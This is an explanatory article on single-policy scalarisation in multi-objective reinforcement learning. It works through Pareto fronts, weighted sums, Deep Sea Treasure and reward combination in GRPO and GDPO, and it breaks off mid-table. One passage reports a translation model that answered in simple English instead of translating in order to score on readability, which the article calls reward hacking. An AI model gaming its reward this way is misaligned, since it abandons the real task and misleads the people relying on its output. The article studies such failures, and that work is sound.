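# Single-Policy Scalarisation in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Its Dependence on Known User Preferences

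## Several rewards, one policy: the problem and its terms

Single-policy scalarisation is a method in multi-objective reinforcement learning for training an artificial agent whose goals conflict. Before training begins, someone states how much each goal matters. A formula then combines the agent's rewards into one number, and the agent learns a single way of behaving that makes this number as large as possible. Typical problems in the field are making a walking robot move fast on little electricity, or managing a reservoir to provide hydropower and water for farms without flooding the shore.

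*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers usually combine several objectives into one reward by hand. For the reservoir, an engineer sets a large penalty for a flood, a reward for power output and a penalty for every step that leaves irrigation demand unmet. The engineer then trains the agent, looks at what it does, and changes the numbers if the behaviour is unsatisfactory. Those numbers amount to a preference between floods, power and crops, although the engineer never has to state it as one.

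### Reinforcement learning with one reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes a state $s$ (the position of a vehicle, say), takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r$, which is a number. The environment then moves to a new state, sometimes at random. This kind of problem is called a Markov decision process (MDP). The agent acts according to a policy $\pi$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state.

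The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of the rewards from the present step onwards:

$$R_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 1$ all rewards count equally, which works for tasks that come to an end. The value of a policy is the return it earns on average. A Q-value is more specific: $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. An agent that had the best achievable Q-values could act optimally just by taking the action with the highest one. Q-learning, the standard textbook algorithm, estimates them from experience with the help of a recursion, the Bellman optimality equation:

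$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward and $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$. In words, the best return from the current state is the next reward plus the discounted best return from the next state. The recursion holds because a return is a sum of rewards. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) stress this point in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, because some ways of combining several objectives make returns no longer additive, and the standard algorithms then don't apply.

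With a single reward, "optimal" has a clear meaning. Each policy's value from a given starting state is one number, so any two policies can be compared, and there is always a deterministic policy with the highest value.

### Deep Sea Treasure and the vector of rewards

Deep Sea Treasure is a small test problem with two rewards, one for treasure and one for time. An agent steers a submarine over a grid ten squares wide and eleven deep, starting in the top left corner and moving one square up, down, left or right at each step. Ten treasures lie on the sea floor, and the more distant ones are worth more. Each step gives a time reward of −1. Reaching a treasure gives a treasure reward equal to its value and ends the episode, which otherwise ends after 1,000 steps. The environment is deterministic. In *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem* (2021), Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues count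 60 squares that the submarine can reach. With four actions in each, a table of about 240 state-action pairs covers the whole problem.

Treasure and time are the two objectives here, and each has its own reward signal. A problem like this is a multi-objective Markov decision process, or MOMDP: an MDP in all respects except that the reward at each step is a vector $\mathbf{r}$ with one entry per objective. A step through open water earns (0, −1). The step onto a treasure worth 50 earns (50, −1). The value of a policy is then a vector as well,

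$$\mathbf{V}^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\, \mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\, \mathbf{r}_3 + \dots\,\right],$$

and so is each Q-value.

The treasure worth 50 is 14 steps away, so the policy that heads straight for it has the undiscounted value (50, −14). Another policy takes 17 steps to reach the treasure worth 74 and has the value (74, −17), which is better on treasure but worse on time. Neither vector is greater than the other, and more training or computation cannot settle which policy is better, because that depends on how the user weighs treasure against time. This is a partial order, in which only some pairs of vectors can be ranked. "The optimal policy" is therefore undefined in an MOMDP until someone adds a preference.

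Some comparisons need no preference, though. A submarine that wanders and reaches the treasure worth 50 in 16 steps has done worse than one that took 14, whatever the user cares about. The general notion is Pareto dominance. A policy $\pi$ dominates a policy $\pi'$ if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one:

$$V_i^\pi \ge V_i^{\pi'} \text{ for all } i, \quad \text{and} \quad V_i^\pi > V_i^{\pi'} \text{ for some } i.$$

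The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy dominates. It is easy to work out in Deep Sea Treasure. Cassimon and colleagues prove that bumping into an obstacle never helps, since the same route without the bump dominates it, and that some route to a treasure dominates every episode that runs out of time. That leaves the shortest route to each treasure, ten outcomes in all.

| Steps | Treasure, original values | Treasure, convex version |
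|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 3 | 11.5 |
| 7 | 5 | 14.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 15.1 |
| 9 | 16 | 16.1 |
| 13 | 24 | 19.6 |
| 14 | 50 | 20.3 |
| 17 | 74 | 22.4 |
| 19 | 124 | 23.7 |

The two columns of treasure values come from different versions of the problem. The original set dates from 2011, and later researchers changed the values to suit their algorithms. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanazawa and Gupta, 2023) lists both sets and reports experiments on each. The later, convex version is easier because weighted sums can in principle find every point on its front. It is also the default map for *Deep-Sea-Treasure* in MO-Gymnasium, a software library of standard test problems, which keeps the original values under the name "deep-sea-treasure-concave". Two papers can therefore report results on Deep Sea Treasure but use rather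 different problems. The worked examples below all use the original values, without discounting.

A published hypervolume confirms the step counts. Researchers often score a front by its hypervolume, the area of the outcomes it dominates, measured from a bad reference point. With the reference point at (0, −200), which represents zero treasure after 200 steps, the ten original pairs give a hypervolume of exactly 22,855. Kanazawa and Gupta report the same number for their algorithm, which found the true front in every run.

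The discount factor is one of two details of the set-up that decide which outcomes count as undominated. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) uses a factor of 0.9 for this environment. The treasure worth 24 arrives on the thirteenth step, so its discounted value is 24 × 0.9¹² ≈ 6.8. The treasure worth 16 arrives on the ninth step, so its discounted value is 16 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 6.9. The nearer treasure is then better on both objectives, and the farther one is no longer on the front.

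The front also depends on whether the agent may act at random. Suppose it tosses a coin at the start and goes either for the treasure worth 1 or for the one worth 124. On average it collects 62.5 in 10 steps, which dominates the direct trip to 50 in 14. The ten outcomes in the table are therefore the front for deterministic policies only. A user who sends the submarine down just once may not care about the average over many trips, because a single trip brings back either 1 or 124.

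### Adding a preference

A scalarisation function supplies the missing ranking. It is a formula $f$ that turns a value vector into one number, usually with a list of weights $\mathbf{w}$ that set the relative importance of the objectives:

$$V_{\mathbf{w}}^\pi = f(\mathbf{V}^\pi, \mathbf{w})$$

The simplest choice is a weighted sum. With weights of 0.5 on treasure and 0.5 on time, the trip to the largest treasure scores 0.5 × 124 − 0.5 × 19 = 52.5, the highest of the ten. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the same trip scores −4.7, and the one-step trip to the smallest treasure scores highest, at −0.8. Changing only the weights has moved the optimal policy from one end of the front to the other.

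Many authors, including Hayes and colleagues, use "utility function" and "scalarisation function" interchangeably, but the terms are worth separating. The user's utility is how much the user values an outcome. The scalarisation function is the formula used in training, which can match that utility closely or badly. An agent that maximises the formula perfectly may therefore still disappoint the user, and nothing during training will reveal the problem.

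Designers can start ruling policies out while knowing very little about the user. They need only assume that getting more of one objective, with the others unchanged, always raises the user's utility. Roijers and colleagues call a function with this property strictly monotonically increasing, and they find it difficult to think of a natural preference without it. Under this assumption, the best policy for the user must lie on the Pareto front, because any policy that dominates another also has higher utility. Designers can therefore safely discard every policy that is not on the front. Many policies often remain, and without further knowledge of the user there is in general no safe way to narrow them down, since for some functions of this kind every policy on the front is the best one under some set of weights.

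A stronger assumption gives a shorter list. If the user's utility is a weighted sum, with positive weights that add up to 1, it is enough to keep a convex coverage set: a set of policies that contains a best one for every possible choice of weights. In symbols, a set $C$ qualifies if

$$\text{for every } \mathbf{w} \text{ there is a } \pi \in C \text{ with } \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^\pi \ge \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \text{ for all policies } \pi'.$$

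The full definition also excludes from $C$ any policy that is not the best under any choice of weights. For the original Deep Sea Treasure, according to *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), two policies are enough, one that goes for the smallest treasure and one that goes for the largest. The other eight points on the Pareto front are not the best under any weighted sum.

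A coverage set need not contain every policy that is optimal for some weights. At the one weighting where the smallest and largest treasures tie, every lottery between them ties as well, so infinitely many policies are optimal. The set can leave out all the lotteries because the two pure policies already match them.

Roijers and colleagues use these definitions to argue that researchers should first establish what is known about the user's utility function and which policies are acceptable, then derive what a solution has to look like. The solution is sometimes the whole Pareto front, but it is a convex coverage set for weighted sums and a single policy for a user whose preference is fully known. Much of the older literature instead followed what they call an axiomatic approach, which takes the Pareto front as the solution to any multi-objective problem and sets out to compute it.

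### Two meanings of "single-policy"

A single-policy method learns one policy for one preference, fixed before training. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (Van Moffaert and Nowé, 2014) describes such methods as adding a scalarisation layer to an ordinary algorithm, with each run converging to a single solution. In the framework it discusses, the agent keeps a separate Q-value for each objective and applies the scalarisation function when it chooses an action. A multi-policy method learns a set of policies that covers many possible preferences, and the choice between them comes afterwards.

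The distinction between single-policy and multi-policy methods is not sharp, because anyone can run a single-policy method many times with different weights and collect the results. Van Moffaert and Nowé reserve the name "multi-policy" for algorithms that find the whole set in one run. Shah and Jeewa count both approaches, calling the repeated runs an outer loop and the single-run algorithm an inner loop. Their own outer loop changes the weights in steps of 0.1, which for two objectives means 11 separate training runs. In Deep Sea Treasure, a problem with 60 squares, each run takes 400,000 steps. The algorithm inside the loop is still a single-policy method, and a user who uses only one of the 11 results is in the same position as a user who trained only that policy.

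Neural networks cause a more serious confusion, because some authors use "single policy" or "single policy network" to mean one network that can produce many different behaviours. One common design is a preference-conditioned policy, a network that takes the preference weights as an extra input and changes its behaviour with them. Kanazawa and Gupta instead give their network one or more random numbers, drawn at the start of each episode and kept until the end, and train it so that different numbers lead towards different points on the Pareto front. They describe the outcome as infinitely many policies from "just a single policy network".

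These designs train only one network, but for the user they are multi-policy methods, because the user can still choose among trade-offs after training. A single-policy method builds the preference into the result, so a user with a different preference needs a new training run. Siddique, Li and Cao (2025) say in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that they took a multi-policy approach because single-policy methods can learn fair policies for fixed user preferences but do not generalise to different ones.

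### Six situations, and where one policy is enough

Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" implies that multi-objective methods are unnecessary, because it holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Roijers and colleagues point out that applying the hypothesis to a problem with several objectives requires someone to specify the scalarisation function and then construct an ordinary MDP whose expected return equals the scalarised value of each policy. They describe three situations in which one of these steps is impossible, infeasible or undesirable. The situations differ mainly in when the user's preference becomes available.

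The easiest case is known weights, where the user can state the preference before training. Scalarisation is then possible, and training has to produce only one policy. For example, a submarine's owner would know the weights if the treasure sells at a fixed price and the submarine's time is paid for at a fixed rate. If the formula is a weighted sum, the converted problem is also easy to solve with standard algorithms. With other formulas, returns in the converted problem may no longer be additive, so special methods can be worth using even though the preference is known.

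With unknown weights, the user's preferences become known only after training. Roijers and colleagues imagine a public transport system that has to balance travel time against pollution. Both can be expressed in money, but the operator pays for pollution with credits whose price changes daily, and computing a new plan every day may take too long. It can be better to compute a set of policies once, including a best one for every possible price, and choose from it each day.

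In the third situation, decision support, nobody ever states the weights. A new train line might speed up the network but spoil a beautiful view, and the decision may fall to a committee that disagrees about how much the view is worth. Training therefore produces a set of policies, and the users pick one by looking at the outcomes. A defender of scalar rewards can object that economists could price the view from the fall in the value of nearby houses. Roijers and colleagues accept this in principle, but argue that setting weights forces people to judge hypothetical trade-offs, which is much harder than choosing between real alternatives, and that decision analysts therefore normally present the alternatives before asking for preferences. Their argument seems right for a choice between ten treasures, which can be listed on one page. It is weaker when the set contains thousands of policies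 and half a dozen objectives, because users then need help even to understand the options.

Hayes and colleagues add three more situations. In one, interactive decision support, the agent learns about the environment and the user at the same time. Someone planning a journey can easily say what money and time are worth to them, but may not know how to weigh comfort until they have ranked a few concrete routes. During training, the agent asks the user to rank such routes and works towards a single policy that fits the answers.

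The dynamic utility function scenario covers preferences that change while the system is in use. One example is military purchasing, where a submarine can take more than ten years to build, during which governments with different priorities come and go. A single policy could be retrained after each change, but the system would perform badly while it adapted. Preparing a set of policies in advance avoids this problem.

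In the review-and-adjust scenario, the user picks a policy from a set, examines it before it is deployed, and may change their mind. The review can also change the problem. Hayes and colleagues describe a traffic controller with city-wide pollution as one of its objectives. A map of the results shows high pollution around a school, so the designers split pollution into two objectives, one for the city and one for sensitive places. No weights in the original problem could have expressed that concern, because the reward vector had no separate entry for pollution in sensitive places.

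Hayes and colleagues assign a single policy to two of the six situations, known utility and interactive decision support, and a set of policies to the other four. The interactive case fits the definition of a single-policy method only loosely. It ends with one policy for one preference, but that preference takes shape during training, so the agent's objective keeps changing until the user's answers settle. The preference is complete before training starts only in the known-utility case. Hayes and colleagues add a condition even there, considering a single-policy algorithm appropriate when the utility function is both completely known and unlikely to change.

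## Weighted sums: what they can and cannot express

Most researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning scalarise with a weighted sum. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to straightforward algorithms and to weights that people can read as relative importance. The paper also notes that a weighted sum cannot select solutions in non-convex regions of the Pareto front or enforce a strict priority of one objective over another. Deep Sea Treasure is an extreme example of the first limitation, though how much the limitation matters there depends on whether the user accepts random policies.

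### Why standard algorithms still work

With weights $\mathbf{w}$, a policy's score is $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^\pi$. Writing out the value vector gives

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^\pi = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k} \gamma^k \mathbf{r}_{k+1}\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k} \gamma^k\, (\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_{k+1})\Big].$$

The second equality holds because the inner product and the expectation are both linear, so weighting the total reward gives the same expected value as weighting each step's reward and then summing. The right-hand side is the policy's value in an ordinary MDP with the same states, actions and transitions, and with scalar reward $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}$.

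In Deep Sea Treasure with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, each step through open water earns −0.5, and the step onto the largest treasure earns 0.5 × 124 − 0.5 = 61.5. The trip there takes 18 open-water steps and one final step, so it earns −9 + 61.5 = 52.5, the same score as applying the weights directly to the value vector (124, −19).

The returns in the scalarised problem are additive, so the Bellman equation applies and Q-learning keeps its convergence guarantee. Roijers and colleagues also note that a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is enough. A weighted sum with positive weights is strictly increasing, so an optimal policy lies on the Pareto front. If a weight is zero, an optimal policy may lie off the front. For example, when returns are undiscounted and time has no weight, a submarine that wanders for 900 steps before collecting the treasure worth 124 scores as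 high as one that goes straight to it.

*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the best achievable score is a convex, piecewise linear function of the weights. Each policy's score changes linearly with the weights, and the best score at any weighting is the highest of these. An optimal policy therefore stays optimal along a whole straight piece of the function, and another policy replaces it only where the slope changes.

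Linearity also makes a weighted sum risk-neutral. At equal weights, the coin toss between the smallest and the largest treasure scores 26.25, the same as a guaranteed treasure of 62.5 in 10 steps would. A user who strongly wants to avoid ending up with the treasure worth 1 cannot express that through the weights.

### Summing early or late

The simplest implementation weights and adds the rewards as they arrive, so the learning algorithm only ever receives one number. Any off-the-shelf algorithm then works unchanged. The alternative is to learn a separate Q-value for each objective and add them up only when choosing an action. Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé (2013), in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give a version for tables. In each state the agent computes

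$$SQ(s,a) = \sum_o w_o\, Q(s,a,o)$$

for every action $a$, where $o$ runs over the objectives, and usually takes the action with the highest result. It then updates each objective's Q-value from that objective's own reward:

$$Q(s,a,o) \leftarrow Q(s,a,o) + \eta\,\big[\, r_o + \gamma\, Q(s',a^*,o) - Q(s,a,o) \,\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $a^*$ is the action with the highest $SQ$ in the next state. All objectives have to use the same $a^*$. If each objective used its own best action instead, the Q-values for treasure would be based on a trip to the largest treasure and the Q-values for time on a trip to the nearest one, and no policy can do both.

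Multiplying each objective's update by its weight and adding the results gives exactly the ordinary Q-learning update for the weighted sum of the rewards. With tables, the two implementations therefore learn the same behaviour, provided they start from matching values and break ties in the same way. Keeping the objectives separate takes more memory (about 480 numbers instead of 240 in Deep Sea Treasure), but it lets the user see that a trip should bring 124 treasure in 19 steps, while the summed version only predicts a score of 52.5. Roijers and colleagues give another reason for problems too large for a table, which is that the separate values may be easier to approximate than their weighted sum.

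An agent that stores separate Q-values for each objective still needs new training when the weights change, because those values describe what happens if it carries on under the old preference. Suppose the agent has trained with a treasure weight of 0.1. It has learned to move down from the start onto the smallest treasure, with the value (1, −1). If it moved right instead, the best continuation under those weights would take it to the treasure worth 2, so the stored value for moving right is (2, −3). Now the user changes both weights to 0.5. Moving down scores 0 and moving right scores −0.5, so the agent still goes for the smallest treasure, although a trip to the largest would score 52.5.

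With neural networks, it can matter when the objectives are summed. Many of these methods calculate an action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than the agent's average from that state, and make actions with positive advantages more likely. An action might have an advantage of +3 on speed and −2 on energy, which weights of 0.5 each reduce to +0.5. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) report in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that summing early removed 60–65% of the aggregated advantage magnitude in their experiments. The updates for different objectives pointed in opposing directions in 36–53% of training steps. Their algorithm, D³PO, keeps one advantage per objective, limits the size of each objective's update separately, and applies the weights at the end.

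Some of this cancellation follows from the weighted sum itself. If an action's loss on one objective equals its gain on another under the user's weights, the agent has no reason to change how often it takes that action. Late weighting makes a difference only because the limits on update size and the rescaling of each objective's signal are non-linear. The evidence is also indirect for single-policy methods, because D³PO trains a preference-conditioned policy, which has to work for every weighting.

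### Weights as exchange rates

Roijers and colleagues illustrate the meaning of weights with a mine that produces several minerals. Each objective is the number of kilos of one mineral, each weight is that mineral's price per kilo, and the weighted sum is the market value of the mine's output. In general, the ratio $w_1/w_2$ is the number of units of objective 2 the user would give up for one more unit of objective 1. Only the ratios between weights matter, so multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change how policies rank, and requiring the weights to add up to 1 is a convention.

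A weighted sum fixes the exchange rate between objectives, however much of each the user already has. A user with equal weights on treasure and time would give up one unit of treasure to save one step, whether the submarine is carrying 2 units or 120. This is reasonable for someone who sells treasure at a fixed price, but much less so for someone who needs 50 units to pay a debt and has little use for more.

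A weight's meaning depends on the units of its objective. Suppose a programmer measures time in tenths of a step, so that each step gives a time reward of −10 instead of −1, and keeps both weights at 0.5. The trip to the largest treasure now scores 62 − 95 = −33, while the trip to the smallest scores 0.5 − 5 = −4.5. The optimal policy has moved from one end of the front to the other, although the environment and the weights are the same. To preserve the original preference, the programmer would have to divide the weight on time by ten.

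Designers often avoid the question of units by rescaling each objective to run from 0 to 1 over its achievable range. Equal weights then make the whole range of treasure, from 1 to 124, worth as much as the whole range of time, from 1 step to 19. This still implies an exchange rate of about 6.8 units of treasure per step, but the rate depends on the map, so adding one very large treasure would change it even if the weights stayed the same.

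### Adding up rewards for language models

Language-model training has made such weighted sums common. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, the model writes several answers to the same prompt. Each answer receives a reward $R_j$, and its advantage is

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)},$$

where $G$ is the number of answers in the group and "std" is their standard deviation. When there are several objectives, the usual practice is to make $R_j$ a weighted combination of their rewards, as *DVAO* (2026) notes.

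*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses seven rewards to train models to write code. The weights are 0.05 each for correct format, valid syntax and successful compilation, 0.25 for running without errors, 0.60 for passing every test, 0.30 for structural similarity to a reference solution and 0.20 for speed. Speed counts only if the program passes every test. A program that fails a test can earn at most 0.70, while one that passes them all earns at least 0.95, so similarity to the reference cannot make up for failing a test.

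Such checks are harder when the rewards are scores that other models produce on scales nobody chose. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that when rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between one reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. With two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98. The objective that varies more dominates training, even if both have the same nominal weight.

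One experiment trained a small Llama model to translate English into Japanese, using the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. Readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, but accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example the model answered in simple English instead of translating, which earned a readability score of 0.99. A GPT-4o-mini judge preferred the trained model to the original only 35.6% of the time. MO-GRPO, which divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them, reached 0.69 on readability and 0.66 on accuracy, and the judge preferred it 68.8% of the time.

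By the plain sum of the two scores, however, the first model is better, with 1.50 against 1.35. GRPO had maximised the sum it was given, and the fault lay in the weights, since nobody had decided that 0.23 more readability was worth 0.05 less accuracy. Ichihara and colleagues call the result reward hacking. It is also a clear case of a scalarisation function that did not match the user's utility.

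#### Normalising before or after the sum

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, object to GRPO's normalisation for a different reason. In their example, two answers are each scored on two rewards that are either 0 or 1. If the answers' total rewards are 0 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.7071 and 0.7071. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, because the standard deviation doubles along with the difference between the totals. The model therefore learns as strongly from an answer that satisfies one objective as from one that satisfies both.

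Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and then rescales across the whole training batch. Before that last step, the totals 0 and 1 still give ±0.7071, but 0 and 2 now give ±1.4142. They compared the two methods on tool use, mathematics and coding. The mathematics runs had separate rewards for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens (pieces of text). AIME is a mathematics competition.

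| Model and test | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tool use | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Too long | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
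| | Too long | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Across the three models and five mathematics tests, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four, and tied in one. On AIME, shortening the answers reduced accuracy, and neither method fully recovered the original model's level. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation did not help. In the tool-use task, accuracy was 29.3% and the model never learned the format.

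However, GDPO also changes the preference. Take four answers, of which only the first earns reward A and only the second and third earn reward B. With equal weights, the first three answers all total 1, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. GDPO gives the first answer 0.63 and the other two 0.37, because reward A is rarer in this group. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves more generally that equal weighted sums need not give equal advantages under this kind of normalisation, and counts this as a benefit because the training signal retains more detail. It is a benefit only if the weighted sum was a rough guess at the user's preferences. If the user's utility is the weighted sum, the three answers are equally good, and GDPO has replaced a fixed trade-off between the rewards with one that changes from group to group.

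Hu and colleagues point out that GRPO keeps the stated weights, since normalising the sum multiplies every advantage in a group by the same factor, but that it distorts how much each prompt counts relative to the others. In their coding experiments, the average scores of GRPO and GDPO were almost identical for three of four model sizes (25.96% and 25.95% respectively on the smallest), and GDPO led by 1.6 points on the largest. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from language-model training, describes four attempts at GDPO variants, none of which beat the existing baseline. The main diagnosis was that the other rewards diluted the signal for correctness. These logs are weaker evidence than the controlled comparisons, since one run was unstable and another ran out of memory.

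Normalisation can cancel a weight completely. If only one reward varies within a group, halving its weight halves both the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation, so dividing one by the other gives the same advantage as before. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) documents this in language-model agents trained with an extra reward for prediction. Changing that reward's coefficient over a tenfold range had no consistent effect on the size of the advantages, and training collapsed at every setting. GDPO avoids this cancellation by applying its weights after normalising each reward.

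Even then, changing the weights may do little. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. The share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method, and it rose clearly only when the length weight was 0.25. Their explanation is that keeping answers short is much easier than getting them right, so the model learns to earn the length reward first, within about 100 training steps.

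The remedy was to give the length reward only for correct answers. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Further changes to the weight had steadier effects. The new length reward is the product of the two original rewards, so the formula is no longer a weighted sum of correctness and length. The designers wanted brevity to count only in correct answers, which no pair of weights on the original rewards can express.

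### The jump in Deep Sea Treasure

Deep Sea Treasure shows that weights can have no effect over wide ranges even when learning is perfect. Let $w$ be the weight on treasure and $1 - w$ the weight on time. Without discounting, the trip to the smallest treasure scores

$$w - (1 - w) = 2w - 1,$$

and the trip to the largest scores

$$124w - 19(1 - w) = 143w - 19.$$

The two are equal at $w = 18/141$, or about 0.128. Below this threshold the smallest treasure is best, and above it the largest is. The long trip brings 123 more units of treasure for 18 more steps, so it is better for anyone who values saving a step at less than 123/18 ≈ 6.8 units.

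The other eight treasures are not the best at any weight because they are worth too little for their distance. To be the best at some weight, a treasure would have to lie on or above the straight line between the two extremes, which starts at 1 unit for one step and rises by 6.8 units per step. At 17 steps the line is at 110.3 and the treasure is worth 74, and at 14 steps the line is at 89.8 and the treasure is worth 50. The other six treasures are also below the line.

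A user who wants the treasure worth 74 can therefore try every weight from 0 to 1 and never get it. Raising the treasure weight from 0.2 to 0.9 changes nothing, but lowering it from 0.13 to 0.12 reduces the treasure collected by 123 units. If the designers first rescale both objectives to run from 0 to 1, the threshold moves to exactly 0.5, because the full range of treasure then trades against the full range of time. A user who gives the two objectives equal importance would then be exactly at the threshold, where a slight change in weight can switch the result from one extreme to the other.

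Discounting moves the threshold too. With a discount factor of 0.9, the largest treasure is worth 124 × 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 18.6 and the 19 time penalties add up to about −8.65, while the trip to the smallest treasure still has the value (1, −1). The scores are now equal when

$$2w - 1 = 27.26w - 8.65,$$

which gives $w \approx 0.303$. Discounting has cut the distant treasure by 85% but the total time penalty by only 54%, so it takes a higher weight on treasure to justify the journey. The other eight treasures still lose at every weight. A designer who sets the treasure weight to 0.2 will send the submarine to the largest treasure without discounting and to the smallest with it.

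Van Moffaert and colleagues used this discount factor in an experiment with eleven weightings, moving from all the weight on treasure to all the weight on time in steps of 0.1. The weighted sum found one solution for the first seven weightings and another for the last four. The switch came between treasure weights of 0.4 and 0.3, as calculated. Without discounting, it would have come between 0.2 and 0.1.

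### The defence: random policies

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) prove in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that if policies may choose actions at random, the set of achievable value vectors is convex, meaning that every point on the straight line between two achievable vectors is also achievable. They argue against the usual view that the eight missing treasures prove weighted sums inadequate. They write that researchers believed for more than a decade that the set had an irregular shape, with hollows that a weighted sum cannot reach. The theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1, and policies that depend only on the current state.

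We can see why by counting how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying each count by the corresponding reward vector and adding the results gives the policy's value vector. The counts only have to satisfy a linear equation for each state, which requires the agent to leave the state as often as it starts there or arrives, after discounting. If two sets of counts satisfy these equations, so does their average, and some policy produces that average. Its value vector lies halfway between those of the two original policies.

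A convex set has no hollows, so every point on its upper edge lies on a straight line that has the whole set on one side. The direction of the line gives the weights. Lu and colleagues conclude that every Pareto-optimal value maximises some weighted sum, although some weights may be zero.

This is consistent with the calculation for Deep Sea Treasure, because allowing random policies changes the front, as with the coin toss between the extremes. Lotteries between the smallest and largest treasures dominate all eight missing treasures. For example, a lottery that picks the largest with probability 8/9 dominates the treasure worth 74, bringing back 110.3 units in 17 steps on average. A user who cares only about averages therefore loses nothing when the weighted sum misses all eight. The theorem does not help someone who makes a single trip, or who cannot accept a random policy, as in a hospital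 or a power station.

#### Ties on flat faces

The theorem guarantees that a suitable weight exists, but not that training with it produces the policy the user wants. Suppose the user wants the even lottery between the smallest and the largest treasure. This lottery is optimal only when the weight is exactly 18/141, where it ties with the two extremes and every other lottery between them, all on one flat face of the set. The learning algorithm may return any of these policies, but it will probably return one of the extremes because most algorithms favour deterministic policies. Any error in the weight, however small, makes one extreme the only optimal policy.

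Lu and colleagues find the same pattern in a small example with two states and two actions. Nearly all weights lead to one of a few deterministic policies at the corners of the set, although almost all the Pareto-optimal values require stochastic policies.

Ties can also cause a weighted sum to miss deterministic policies. In the convex version of Deep Sea Treasure, the treasures at 13, 14 and 17 steps are worth 19.6, 20.3 and 22.4. The value rises by 0.7 per extra step, so the three lie on a straight line. The middle one is therefore optimal only at a treasure weight of 1/1.7 ≈ 0.588, where all three tie.

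CAPQL, the algorithm that Lu and colleagues propose, removes the ties by rewarding randomness. At every step it adds the same bonus to each objective's reward: a constant $\alpha$ times the entropy of the policy's action probabilities. Entropy is zero when the policy always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. With weights that add up to 1, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_{t+1} + \alpha\, H(\pi(s_t))\big)\Big],$$

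where $H$ is the entropy. The bonus bends the flat faces outwards. Lu and colleagues prove that each positive weighting then has exactly one best value vector, which moves smoothly as the weights change, and that every Pareto-optimal value of the modified problem corresponds to some weighting.

A simplified Deep Sea Treasure shows the effect. Suppose the submarine's only decision is a single choice between the smallest and the largest treasure, without discounting. If $p$ is the probability of choosing the largest, the best policy satisfies

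$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{(141w - 18)/\alpha}.$$

| Treasure weight $w$ | $p$ at $\alpha = 0.1$ | $p$ at $\alpha = 1$ | $p$ at $\alpha = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| 0.120 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.128 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
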